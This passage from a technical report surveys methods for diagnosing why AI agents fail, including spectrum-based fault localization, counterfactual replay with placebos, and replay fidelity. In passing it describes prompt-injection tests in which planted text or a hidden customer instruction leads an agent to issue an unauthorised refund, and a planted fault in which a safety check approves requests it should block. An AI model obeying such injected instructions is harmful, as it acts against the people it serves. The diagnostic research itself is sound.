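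Testing all pairs can still miss many faults. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites analyses of fault reports in which testing all pairs could detect over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. In *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), a study of industrial embedded software, the figures were 52% and 57%, and testing every set of four raised the total to 60%. The faults in that study were planted, and may behave differently from accidental ones. None of these figures comes from AI agents, but Kimi in Codex CLI did well on one benchmark and badly on another, which suggests that triples of model, scaffold and task will matter.

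The larger obstacle is randomness. The deduction above works only if a faulty pair fails every time, but a badly matched model and scaffold may succeed less often instead. In a two-by-two comparison with an average pass rate of 75%, it takes about 28 independent runs of each pairing, or more than 110 in all, for a residual of 8 points to be twice its standard error.

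## How well has spectrum analysis worked on AI agents?

So far, each column in the activity matrices has stood for a whole part of the test, such as the model or the grader, and ordinary reruns couldn't separate the parts. But an agent's actions vary between reruns. It may type a poor search query on the first attempt and a better one on the second. If each action has its own column, repeating a failed task gives SBFL differing runs to compare.

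*Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMAS, a tool built on this idea. It diagnoses failures in multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles, such as a planner and a web surfer, take turns at one task. FAMAS tries to identify the responsible agent and its decisive action, the one after which the run was certain to fail.

In one example, a team of agents has to find the volume of a fish bag, as calculated in a University of Leicester paper about how to feed a dragon. At step 3, the web agent searches with a poor description of the paper, gets the wrong results and misleads the other agents. It repeats the mistake at step 21. A language model that read the log attributed the failure to step 11, where the words "Error" and "file not found" appear. In four more runs of the task, the two that failed included the poor search and the two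 that succeeded used a better one.

### From 21 logs to one suspect

FAMAS reruns the failed task 20 times and keeps all 21 logs, whether the runs passed or failed. A language model reads each log in short pieces and reduces it to triples of agent, action and resulting state, such as "web agent, searches for the paper, gets irrelevant results". Two logs can describe the same step in different words, so FAMAS groups the triples by agent and has the language model merge those that mean the same thing. Each merged triple gets a column in the activity matrix.

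The score starts from a standard formula called Kulczynski2. As before, *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing runs that contain the action, and *F* is the total number of failing runs:

Kulczynski2 = ½ × (*f*/*F* + *f*/(*f* + *p*))

This averages the same two shares that Ochiai multiplies together. Ge and colleagues then make four changes:

- If an action occurs *n* times in a run, that run adds 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ to *f* or *p* instead of 1. This gives less weight to routine steps, such as planning, that keep recurring.
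- If the action occurs *n* times in the original failed run, FAMAS multiplies its score by 1 + log *n* / log(1/0.9), because agents often retry a step that went wrong.
- FAMAS multiplies the score by 1 + *γ*, where *γ* is the share of the agent's runs that contain the action.
- It also multiplies the score by 1 + *β*, where *β* is the action's share of everything the agent did across all the runs.

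The factors *γ* and *β* keep an agent that rarely appears from dropping out of the ranking.

The multiplier for repeats in the failed run is the strongest of the three. It multiplies the score of an action that occurs twice in that run by 7.6, while *γ* and *β* together can at most quadruple a score. None of the three depends on which reruns passed, so FAMAS is partly SBFL and partly a search for actions the agent repeated.

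### The test on Who&When

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of these systems, and each contributes one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and have up to 65 steps. Three experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive action in every log.

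The creators of Who&When had also tried three ways of getting a language model to read a log and name the mistake. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it noticed an error, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Ge and colleagues reran all three with GPT-4o, with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of logs on which each method was right:

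| Method | Responsible agent, all logs | Decisive action, all logs | Decisive action, generated systems | Decisive action, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once, with answer | 54.6 | 10.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step, with answer | 35.0 | 19.7 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving, with answer | 46.5 | 18.6 | 24.0 | 6.9 |
| FAMAS with Tarantula's formula | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 6.9 |
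| FAMAS with Ochiai's formula | 54.3 | 21.7 | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| FAMAS | 57.6 | 29.3 | 23.8 | 41.4 |

When they weren't given the correct answer, all three reading methods found fewer decisive actions than random choice did. It is fairer to compare FAMAS with the versions that were given the answer, since grading its reruns also requires the answer.

FAMAS has the best overall score for finding both the responsible agent and the decisive action, but it leads on agents by only about six logs out of 184. Its lead on decisive actions comes entirely from Magentic-One, where it found 24 of 58 and no reading method found more than five. On the generated systems it found 30 of 126, while the step-by-step reader found 32 and random choice would find about 24.

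The four changes to the formula also helped most on Magentic-One. Plain Kulczynski2 found 14 decisive actions there and the full formula found 24, compared with 25 and 30 on the generated systems. A long run gives an agent more chances to repeat its mistakes, so the large multiplier for repeats may explain much of the larger gain. Ge and colleagues also tried other values for the 0.9 on the same 184 logs, and their default was among the best, so the score would probably be somewhat lower on new logs.

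Newer models have made reading the log more competitive with spectrum analysis. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the step-by-step method with DeepSeek-V3.2 and gave the model the answers to the tasks. The model found the labelled step in 36.5% of the generated systems' logs and 17.2% of the Magentic-One logs. Its total of 56 out of 184 is slightly more than FAMAS found, and it needed no reruns, though FAMAS is still well ahead on the Magentic-One logs. The two papers' figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o also did better on the Magentic-One logs in the later paper.

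All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which may be wrong. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When generally marks the first mistake, and a capable agent may recover from that. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked such labels on coding agents by restarting failed runs from points along the way. They tested ten steps that a human annotator had labelled, and the agent's chance of success didn't fall at five of them.

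A method can also match the labels without finding a cause. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their own set of customer-service failures. They recommend comparing every method with the best simple rule of this kind. Ge and colleagues compared FAMAS only with picking a step at random, which is easier to beat.

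FAMAS is also slow. A diagnosis took 105 minutes on average, with an average of 38 minutes for a generated system and 248 for Magentic-One. The reruns took more than half of that time, and processing the logs with a language model took nearly all the rest. Calculating the scores took less than a minute. With five reruns instead of 20, FAMAS found 46 decisive actions on average instead of 54, so an evaluator could save most of the rerun time for a modest loss of accuracy.

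### What if every run fails?

The version of FAMAS that uses Tarantula's formula found nothing on the generated systems. The formula uses the share of passing runs that contain an action, which is zero divided by zero when no run passes. A program that treats this as zero will give every action in the failed run a score of 1, so they all tie for first place, and Ge and colleagues counted such a tie as a miss.

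The other formulas still produce a ranking, but it no longer means the same thing. With no passing runs, *p* is zero for every action, and Ochiai becomes

*f* / √(*F* × *f*) = √(*f*/*F*)

This score is the square root of the share of failing runs that contain the action. It measures how often the action recurs, with no baseline for comparison, so a harmless step that the agent takes every time gets a perfect score.

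Take an invented case with 15 failing and six passing runs. The agent always begins by writing a plan, and it makes a bad search in 12 of the failures and none of the passes:

| Action | Failing runs (of 15) | Passing runs (of 6) | Ochiai, all 21 runs | Ochiai, failing runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a plan | 15 | 6 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Makes the bad search | 12 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The passing runs lower the harmless plan's score enough to rank the bad search first. Without them, the plan ranks first, and adding more failing runs of the same kind won't change the order.

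Kulczynski2 reduces to ½ + *f*/(2*F*), and another common formula, Jaccard, reduces to *f*/*F*. Both then rank actions in the same order as Ochiai. In Ge and colleagues' results, the three formulas score identically on the generated systems but not on Magentic-One, which suggests that few of the generated systems ever passed a rerun. Each formula found 25 decisive actions in the generated systems' 126 logs, one more than random choice would find.

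They did better at naming the responsible agent, with 50.8% accuracy against 29.1% for random choice, but that may not show much diagnostic ability either. Some agents act far more often than others, so guessing a busy agent can score well. Bi and colleagues left agent-level accuracy out of their own evaluation for this reason.

Tasks with no passing runs are common. Shen and colleagues ran an agent based on an open model eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent passed 77 tasks every time and never passed 28. Those 28 tasks produced 224 failed runs, nearly 60% of all failures. Shen and colleagues say that a task the agent almost never passes has "nothing to localize", because the agent's chance of success is already close to zero before it takes its first step.

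A test the model never passes is therefore the hardest case for SBFL. It is also the usual case when developers argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An evaluator could use passing runs from a stronger model, but the two models will differ in many actions that have nothing to do with the failure, and all of these actions would look suspicious too.

### The columns FAMAS doesn't have

FAMAS has columns only for agents and their actions, with none for the grader, the environment, the instructions or the model's ability. It also treats every pass or fail as correct. It therefore attributes every failure to an agent's action, even when the cause is something else.

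The grader that read 0.61 as 2 did so only when the agent laid out its output in a certain way. Over many reruns, SBFL would correctly find that this layout correlates with failure. FAMAS would then report the agent's formatting as the decisive error, although the fault is in the grader.

Who&When can't reveal this kind of mistake, because every log in it is labelled with an agent at fault. According to *FALAT* (2026), the generated teams worked on tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and from AssistantBench. Dong and colleagues found several broken tasks in AssistantBench. If Who&When contains similar cases, they are labelled as an agent's fault.

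In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) deliberately removed such cases from a later benchmark. They collected 500 candidate runs by coding agents and discarded more than a quarter of them, 88 because the task description was ambiguous and another 48 because the tests checked requirements that the description never mentioned. This makes sense for studying agents' mistakes, but it means the benchmark can't show whether a method would recognise a faulty harness.

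Even when FAMAS names the right action, the evaluator has to work out why it went wrong. The poor search in the dragon example could come from a model that can't write good queries or from instructions that describe the paper badly. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that finding where a failure began doesn't explain it or show that a proposed change would fix it.

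### Later tests and a second spectrum method

Two other teams have compared FAMAS with their own methods. Wang, Xie and Huo used 102 failed coding runs, averaging 52 steps, that remained after further filtering. They gave FAMAS at least three runs per task, preferring passing runs and using extra failures where there were none, and had a language model make the final choice from its ranking. FAMAS found the labelled step in 30.4% of cases, compared with 52.0% for their own tool, which reads the test failures before investigating the log. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the gap narrowed, with FAMAS at 52.0% and their tool at 65.7%. FAMAS normally uses 20 reruns, so working with as few as three runs made this a demanding test.

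Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*, compared ten methods on failures from workflows that people build by connecting ready-made steps in a diagram. FAMAS scored lowest, picking the faulty step in 51.3% of cases. Their own tool reached 84.4%, and DoVer, which edits runs and replays them, reached 79.6%. Ma and colleagues attribute the low score to FAMAS relying on correlation without accounting for what each step is for or how the steps depend on one another. The workflows' fixed structure may also have lowered the score. If most runs pass through the same steps, those steps have nearly identical columns and are hard to tell apart.

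Both teams had an incentive to favour their own tool, but they agree that SBFL alone is not the best available way to find an agent's mistake.

Ge, Xie and colleagues, who developed FAMAS, have since used SBFL for a different purpose. Their SkillMorph (*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, 2026) looks for faults in "skills", which are files of written guidance that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. This report counts skills as part of the harness.

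The guidance itself can't supply the columns, because an agent loads a whole document and nothing records which sentences it followed. SkillMorph therefore ranks the agent's actions with a version of Ochiai, and a language model traces the most suspicious ones back to the guidance. It differs from FAMAS in three main ways:

- It adds up the evidence from several related tasks. An action that goes badly in one task but appears in successful runs of others becomes less suspicious.
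- It counts an action in a passing run as evidence of failure if the action caused an error that the agent later repaired. Otherwise a lucky recovery would help to clear a faulty action.
- After each rewrite of the guidance, it gives more weight to actions that have become more common in failures and less to those that have become rarer.

The first change partly gets around the zero-pass problem, since passing runs of other tasks can show that reading files or writing a plan is harmless. It can't help with an action that only the failed task requires.

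Ge and colleagues tested the rewritten skills on software tasks they hadn't used for the rewriting. The agent's success rate rose from 75.4% to 92.2% with the same model and scaffold, which means many of the original failures were not due to a missing ability. The best of four other methods for rewriting skills reached 89.4%. These results don't show how much SBFL contributed, because the researchers removed the repeated runs, the history and the tracing step in turn, but never replaced the suspiciousness score with something simpler.

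### Faults planted around the agents

All of these tests except SkillMorph's depend on people's judgement of where a run went wrong. AgentChaosBench avoids this by planting the faults. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, took five multi-agent applications, including one that writes books and one that answers questions from a database, and interfered with the connections between their parts. They made tools fail or respond about 15 seconds late, corrupted tool output, sent requests to the wrong agent, and made a safety check approve requests it should have blocked. They used ten types of fault and five inputs per application, which produced 250 faulty runs, plus 25 clean ones.

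The planted faults are in the software around the model, and Who&When doesn't label faults of that kind. Zhang and colleagues removed every trace of the planting from the records and asked five language models what had gone wrong. The best model named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. In the 225 faulty runs with a known location, the models' first choice of component was right 20% to 31% of the time. They got both the type and the location right in only 8% to 22% of these runs.

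Accuracy depended heavily on whether the record contained an explicit error. When a tool returned an error message, every model's top three guesses included the right type of fault in at least 23 of 25 cases. When a safety check was bypassed, no model's top three included it in more than one of 25 cases.

Zhang and colleagues also gave three of the models a clean run of the same input for comparison. This is the basic idea of SBFL, with one run of each kind. For the largest of the three, it raised the share of runs with the right type in the top three by 10.7 percentage points. The gain was 55 points for oversized responses and 35 for slow tools, because a clean run shows the normal size and delay.

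Comparing the clean run with the faulty one didn't help with the bypassed safety check, because the check recorded an approval in both and nothing in the records distinguished a forged approval from a real one. A spectrum method would have the same difficulty, since its column for "the check approved the request" would contain a 1 for both runs. Zhang and colleagues tested only language models that read the records, and left specialised diagnosis methods for later work.

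## Do new runs built to test an explanation do better?

The methods in the previous section look for a cause in finished runs. Even FAMAS, which repeats the failed task, changes nothing between repeats and only counts which actions go together with failure. The alternative is to change only the suspected cause and run the agent again. If that cause is real, the result should change too.

Finished runs can be misleading even in large numbers. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) analysed saved runs from ActBench, a safety test that plants malicious text where an agent will read it. In 84.9% of the runs where the attack worked, the text had arrived in a response from an online service. This figure mostly reflects the benchmark's design, since 84.6% of the tasks that could be classified delivered the attack that way, so it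 is weak evidence that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the kind of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is compatible with no difference.

Reading logs one at a time has a different problem. The labels in Who&When are supposed to name the step whose correction would have made the run succeed, but the annotators had to judge this without testing any corrections. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible mistake, and in seven, the labelled step had no clear error. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the other 15 cases, but in only 7% of the uncertain ones.

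### Building new tasks around an explanation

Huang and colleagues' ProbeAgent tests an explanation by predicting what the agent will do on new tasks. It starts from a benchmark task that the agent fails and builds a variant, which must pass the admission checks described earlier. The reviewing model rejected 638 candidates that had passed the execution checks. It found a grader that didn't check the requested outcome in 323 building rounds and an environment that gave away the solution in 51. The reviewer is the same model as the builder, run in a separate session, so it may miss some of the same flaws.

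When the agent fails an admitted task, a language model reads the run and writes an explanation with four parts: what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under what condition (the trigger), and what it should have done. In an example from Huang and colleagues, much like the invoice case, the agent computes a total and stops without saving the report.

ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger and change the rest, such as the subject, the data, the tools or the output format. An analysis of a spreadsheet file might become a database query that still requires a saved file. The same agent attempts each sibling, normally three times, and a language model judges whether the same error recurred. Saving a wrong total doesn't count as the same error, nor does trying to save and failing.

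A sibling counts once, however many of its attempts show the error. The verdict depends on how many siblings count:

| Siblings tested | Siblings where the error recurred | Verdict | Explanations (of 119) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | At least two thirds | Agent behaviour | 20 (16.8%) |
| Three or more | Some, but under two thirds | Weak | 26 (21.8%) |
| Three or more | None | Task-specific | 48 (40.3%) |
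| Fewer than three | Any number | Unverified | 25 (21.0%) |

ProbeAgent had produced 239 explanations, but only these 119 were tested before the budget ran out. Of the 94 with enough siblings, about half never recurred. A language model's explanation of a failed run can therefore sound convincing without predicting what the agent will do next.

An explanation that never recurs may still be right about the original run. The error could have been a chance slip, or the siblings could have lost the real trigger. Rare errors are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent makes the same error in a fixed share of runs on every task with the trigger, and ProbeAgent tests three siblings three times each. If the runs are independent, the rule gives these verdicts:

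| Share of runs with the error | Agent behaviour | Weak | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| 10% | 18% | 43% | 39% |

An error that affects one run in ten on every such task thus has a 39% chance of being called task-specific.

The design also lacks a comparison group, because every sibling contains the trigger. Suppose the explanation is that the agent fails to save its work after a long calculation. If it fails to save just as often after short ones, the error will still recur in the siblings and seem to confirm the explanation. In SBFL terms, the trigger's column contains only 1s, and matched tasks without the trigger would add the 0s needed for comparison.

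### Does a recurring error belong to the model?

ProbeAgent runs the siblings with the same model in the same scaffold, so a recurring failure shows stable behaviour of the two together. If the scaffold's prompt told the invoice agent to answer in chat, the missing file would recur across siblings, and ProbeAgent would label it agent behaviour. That label is correct for the agent as a whole, but it doesn't show that the model can't save files.

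Huang and colleagues' data show how much the scaffold can matter. They ran Claude Sonnet 5 in several scaffolds, starting from the same four tasks. In Terminus 2, they collected 105 failures and 46% of runs timed out. In OpenHands, Goose and opencode, they collected 30 to 40 failures each and 12% to 13% of runs timed out. Only two of the six possible pairs of these four scaffolds shared any specific type of failure.

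This doesn't prove that the scaffolds caused the other failures. ProbeAgent generated different tasks for each setup, and 64% of its failure types contain only one failure, so there was little chance of overlap. Huang and colleagues also replayed a fixed set of tasks across setups, but 18 runs per setup were too few to distinguish most of the setups. An evaluator could get a clearer answer by using the siblings for one explanation as the tasks in a crossed comparison.

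### Editing a failed run and letting it continue

DoVer returns to a saved point in the failed run, changes one message, and lets the agents continue from there, whereas a new task changes many details at once. It works on teams with an orchestrator, an agent that makes the plan and sends instructions to the others.

DoVer first splits the log wherever the orchestrator made a new plan, because each plan may fail for a different reason. For each part, GPT-4o suggests which step was faulty and writes a correction, which can change the plan or an instruction to another agent. DoVer runs each correction three times to allow for randomness. GPT-5 then judges whether the agents carried out the correction and how many milestones they reached, out of at most five taken from a human solution.

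Ma and colleagues call an explanation validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They call it partially validated if fewer succeed but at least two runs carry out the correction and gain more than 20% of the milestones, and refuted if the agents carry out the correction but make no such progress. All other results are inconclusive.

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
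|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, more level 1 tasks | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

In a second framework, on school mathematics problems, 49.0% of runs succeeded after a correction.

One refuted explanation was that the web agent had failed to find a data file, which it had already opened. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. Someone who only read the log could have kept believing that explanation indefinitely.

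The inconclusive cases are more useful for separating model failures from harness failures. In one, the agents had to find a paper linked at the bottom of an article. DoVer told the web agent to jump to the footer, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues added a scroll-to-bottom tool and repaired the handling of PDF files. DoVer's corrections could then solve three previously inconclusive cases, so the harness was at least partly responsible for those failures.

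### What would have happened without the edit?

DoVer runs each correction three times but doesn't also continue the run three times with the original message, so some of its successes may be luck.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, show how unstable such results can be. They collected 600 runs from three multi-agent frameworks on web tasks, with the temperature at zero. When they reran 54 of the successful ones three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. Successes were rare, so many of the 54 had probably been lucky. Restarting failed runs from the beginning, with no information about what had gone wrong, turned 6.9% of 536 failures into successes within three attempts.

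In one of these apparent repairs, the agents had to find how often it snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. In both the original run and the rerun, the web pages they retrieved didn't contain the weather records. The agents still gave the accepted answer of 30% in the rerun, but admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns. The rerun was therefore marked correct even though the problem that caused the original failure remained.

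Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with luck by adding a placebo. They restore the run to a chosen step, replace the agent's action and continue five times. They then restore the same step, repeat the agent's *original* action and continue another five times. The effect of the edit is the difference:

Effect = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

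The test tasks come from a simulated shop's back office. Canale and Soulis selected failures that usually recurred when they restarted the run at its first irreversible action. Yet when they replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

That rate would be a serious problem for a method without a placebo. If a useless correction succeeds by luck 27.7% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least two of three runs succeed, and DoVer would then count the explanation as validated. The rate of lucky successes in DoVer could be much lower, because its agents and tasks are different. Unguided reruns rarely worked in the web tasks of Luan and colleagues. But nobody measured the rate for DoVer, so we can't tell how many of its validated explanations are correct.

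A placebo can also reveal a harmful edit. In one failed run from the simulated shop, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure rewrote the email and raised the success rate from one in five to five in five. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier, and all five continuations from that edit failed. In the placebo, which kept the original action at that step, three of five succeeded, so the edit had made things worse. Without the placebo, the edit would have looked wrong but harmless.

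*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tries three replacements for a step and labels the step causally responsible if any of them leads to success. This rule is reasonable if the rest of the run is deterministic. But if each continuation has a 27.7% chance of succeeding by luck, the rule will label an irrelevant step causally responsible 62% of the time.

On three of its four benchmarks, CausalFlow also predicts the outcome of the edited run instead of executing it, so a predicted success there leaves the explanation untested. On one of these, a medical browsing benchmark, it reports repairing 44.5% of failures, compared with 6.7% for the best rival method. On the programming benchmark, the only one where it ran the repaired code, it repaired 41.2%, while a simple method that asks the model to revise its own answer repaired 80.3% but made larger changes.

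### Redrawing one decision at a time

An evaluator can also test a step without writing a correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that returns to a step and lets the same model choose again. If the failure rate falls, the original decision mattered.

The tool offers four other changes: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history the model sees, and switching to another model for the rest of the run. All but the first could help separate model faults from harness faults. For example, if a tool returned a garbled file, the evaluator could supply the correct contents and see whether the same model succeeds.

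Shah runs each change many times and reports the share of bad outcomes with a confidence interval. After one decision changes, the model also makes all its later decisions again, so an early, irrelevant step can seem important because repeating it also repeats the step that caused the failure. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to obey, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The rule should identify the decision to obey as the cause, rather than the refund command that followed from it.

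Sometimes a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when it is redrawn, meaning the model chooses again. Redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step's effect is also 0.91. Redrawing only the second step leaves the first one wrong, so the failure rate falls to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. The two steps' effects add up to 1.61, which is more than the total effect.

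The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a step's effect over the possible orders in which the steps could be redrawn. Redrawing either step lowers the failure rate by 0.70 if the other is still wrong, and by 0.21 if the other has already been redrawn. Each step's share is therefore 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91. On an artificial example with these numbers and a third, irrelevant step, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the third. The program also found the decisive step in a three-step example.

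These artificial examples are the only validation, so we don't know how well the method finds faults in real agents. The rule for the latest step also has a weakness when the harness is unreliable. Suppose the agent does everything right, but a faulty grader randomly rejects 30% of correct work. After such a rejection, going back to any step, including the last, gives a pass 70% of the time, so the rule would blame the agent's final action. A placebo rerun, with the action left unchanged, would also pass 70% of the time, and the difference would correctly be zero.

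### Does the restored run start from the same place?

All these methods rely on being able to return the agent to an earlier moment. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued that researchers should have to show that they can do this. They want anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure to restore the run to a point before the failure, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They also want a measurement of how closely an unedited restored run follows the original. They found several methods that edit and continue runs, including DoVer and Causal Agent Replay, but none that reported this measurement.

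Their experiment shows why it is needed. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed script so that the model couldn't add randomness. They used a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the saved data, to confirm that each restored state was identical to the saved one. Even so, the restored run departed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%.

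The program used a stream of pseudo-random numbers to decide which tool calls would fail, but the saved state didn't include its position in that stream. A restored run therefore had different tool failures. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position too, all 24 runs matched at both rates.

Comparing copies restored from the same state would have missed the problem, because all five started from the same wrong position and so agreed in every case. Comparing only the final grades would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call until it worked and the grades never differed. A real model might give up or try something else, but the experiment didn't measure that.

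*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found similar problems in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. Liu and Lu re-ran the saved code from all 71 failed runs in an old collection, without a model. They counted a replay as faithful if the printed text, the database changes and the verdict all matched the original in two attempts. With the recorded settings, 42 runs replayed faithfully. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did.

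Most of this gap of 26 came from small differences in text, such as a login token's expiry time. Comparing only the databases and the verdicts reduced the gap to four, with one run too slow to finish, and comparing the verdicts alone eliminated it. These looser checks suit some purposes, but a live agent reads the printed text and might act on a difference in it.

Even the strict check can miss a difference between replays. In one case, two replays matched on everything it covered, including the databases. Liu and Lu then ran the same short program in both. The program logged out and tried an older login token, which worked in only one replay. The app keeps its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so the saved database changes didn't include it.

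Discarding unfaithful replays can also bias a study. With the recorded settings, all 41 runs with at most one login replayed faithfully, but only one of the 30 with more logins did. Those 30 included every run that used several apps. Keeping only the faithful replays would have excluded nearly all the more complicated failures.

### What must stay fixed?

An edit should leave everything before it unchanged. This includes the model version and settings, the scaffold, the conversation, the files and databases, and anything programs hold in memory, such as login tokens and the state of random number generators. The grader must also stay the same, unless it is the part under test.

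Some of this is outside the evaluator's control. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a commercially hosted model, and none of the four comparable pairs of replies matched, whereas all 34 pairs matched on a system they controlled.

The edited history also has to match the actual state of the environment. Suppose the invoice agent's save command didn't work, and the evaluator edits the history to show that it did. The agent will carry on, but the folder will still be empty and the run will fail again. To test whether the failed save caused the original failure, the evaluator has to put the file in the folder as well.

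### How many repeats?

If everything is deterministic, one run with the edit and one without are enough. With a random model, the evaluator has to compare two success rates. Suppose the run succeeds 20% of the time without the edit. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a standard approximation gives these numbers:

| Success rate with the edit | Continuations needed with the edit, and again without it |
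|---|---|
| 80% | About 13 |
| 60% | About 27 |
| 40% | About 90 |
| 30% | About 310 |

Three continuations with an edit and three without are too few to test it. Even if all three succeed with the edit and all three fail without it, the two-sided *p*-value is 0.10. Five of each are enough only for the clearest results. In the shop example, five successes against one gives a *p*-value of 0.048, but four against one would give 0.21. An evaluator who tries many edits on the same run needs stronger evidence, because some edits will look good by chance.

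A few repeats per task can be enough to estimate an average over many tasks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose an experiment with 288 saved states and three repeats of each version, which they estimate could detect an average difference of 8 to 10 percentage points. That would show whether a kind of edit helps in general, but three repeats would provide little evidence about why any particular run failed.

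## Can any set of probes show that a model lacks an ability?

No set of probes can prove that a model lacks an ability, because the claim covers every possible harness and an evaluator can try only a few. Suppose a model fails a task in a dozen harnesses, and every check of the instructions, environment and grader finds no errors. A thirteenth harness could still produce a legitimate pass, and that one pass would be enough to show that the model has the ability.

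SBFL only points a programmer to a suspicious line, but the programmer can then read the line, change it and rerun the failing test. Someone who suspects that a model lacks an ability has no such line to check. The closest equivalent to a repair is more training, which changes a huge number of the model's parameters at once. If the model then passes, the training may have added the ability or made the model better at showing one it already had.

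Logic or arithmetic can sometimes prove that a model lacks an ability when probes can't. No model can solve a puzzle that has no solution, and a model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out a list that needs 80,000. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that language models of the usual design can't solve many step-by-step problems if they must answer immediately. In theory, every intermediate step the model writes extends what it can compute. These proofs apply to a model under a particular restriction, but evaluators usually want to know what it could do without that restriction.

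### When does a pass count?

A model can pass a test by coincidence. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin give the example of a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without adding. They suggest changing one of the numbers and, separately, the wording. If the model is adding, its answer should change with the number but not with the wording. The model in the example would fail the first check, because it would still answer 57 to 24 + 34.

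Harding and Sharadin also require a model to succeed reliably before it counts as having an ability. A program that picks every token at random could produce any correct answer, but nobody would credit it with many abilities. A single pass therefore shows that a model has an ability only when luck is an unlikely explanation. Random guessing will almost never produce a working 500-line program, but it gets a four-way multiple-choice question right a quarter of the time. They add that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, even one success may be a concern.

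### What does "able" mean?

Harding and Sharadin propose that a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to do a task if the task is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has intentions. They define the model as its architecture and trained parameters, and count the prompt, the method of picking tokens and most of the scaffold as background conditions.

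On this definition, an evaluator should discard the runs in which the model didn't try, which can be a lot of them. In its study of hacking exercises, AISI found that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. But Harding and Sharadin warn that if a model tries on only a narrow range of tasks, the remaining runs are weak evidence of a general ability.

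Other people use "able" more strictly. They may mean that the model succeeds in one particular harness, or that it succeeds after a reasonable amount of work on the harness. Suppose we count a week of work as reasonable. The same results then give different answers:

| What happened | Able in the original harness? | Able with reasonable effort? | Able with the best possible elicitation? |
|---|---|---|---|
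| The model passes once an evaluator deletes a misleading line from the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model passes after specialists spend three months on a new scaffold | No | No | Yes |
| The model fails in every harness anyone has tried, including after a week's work | No | No | Unknown |

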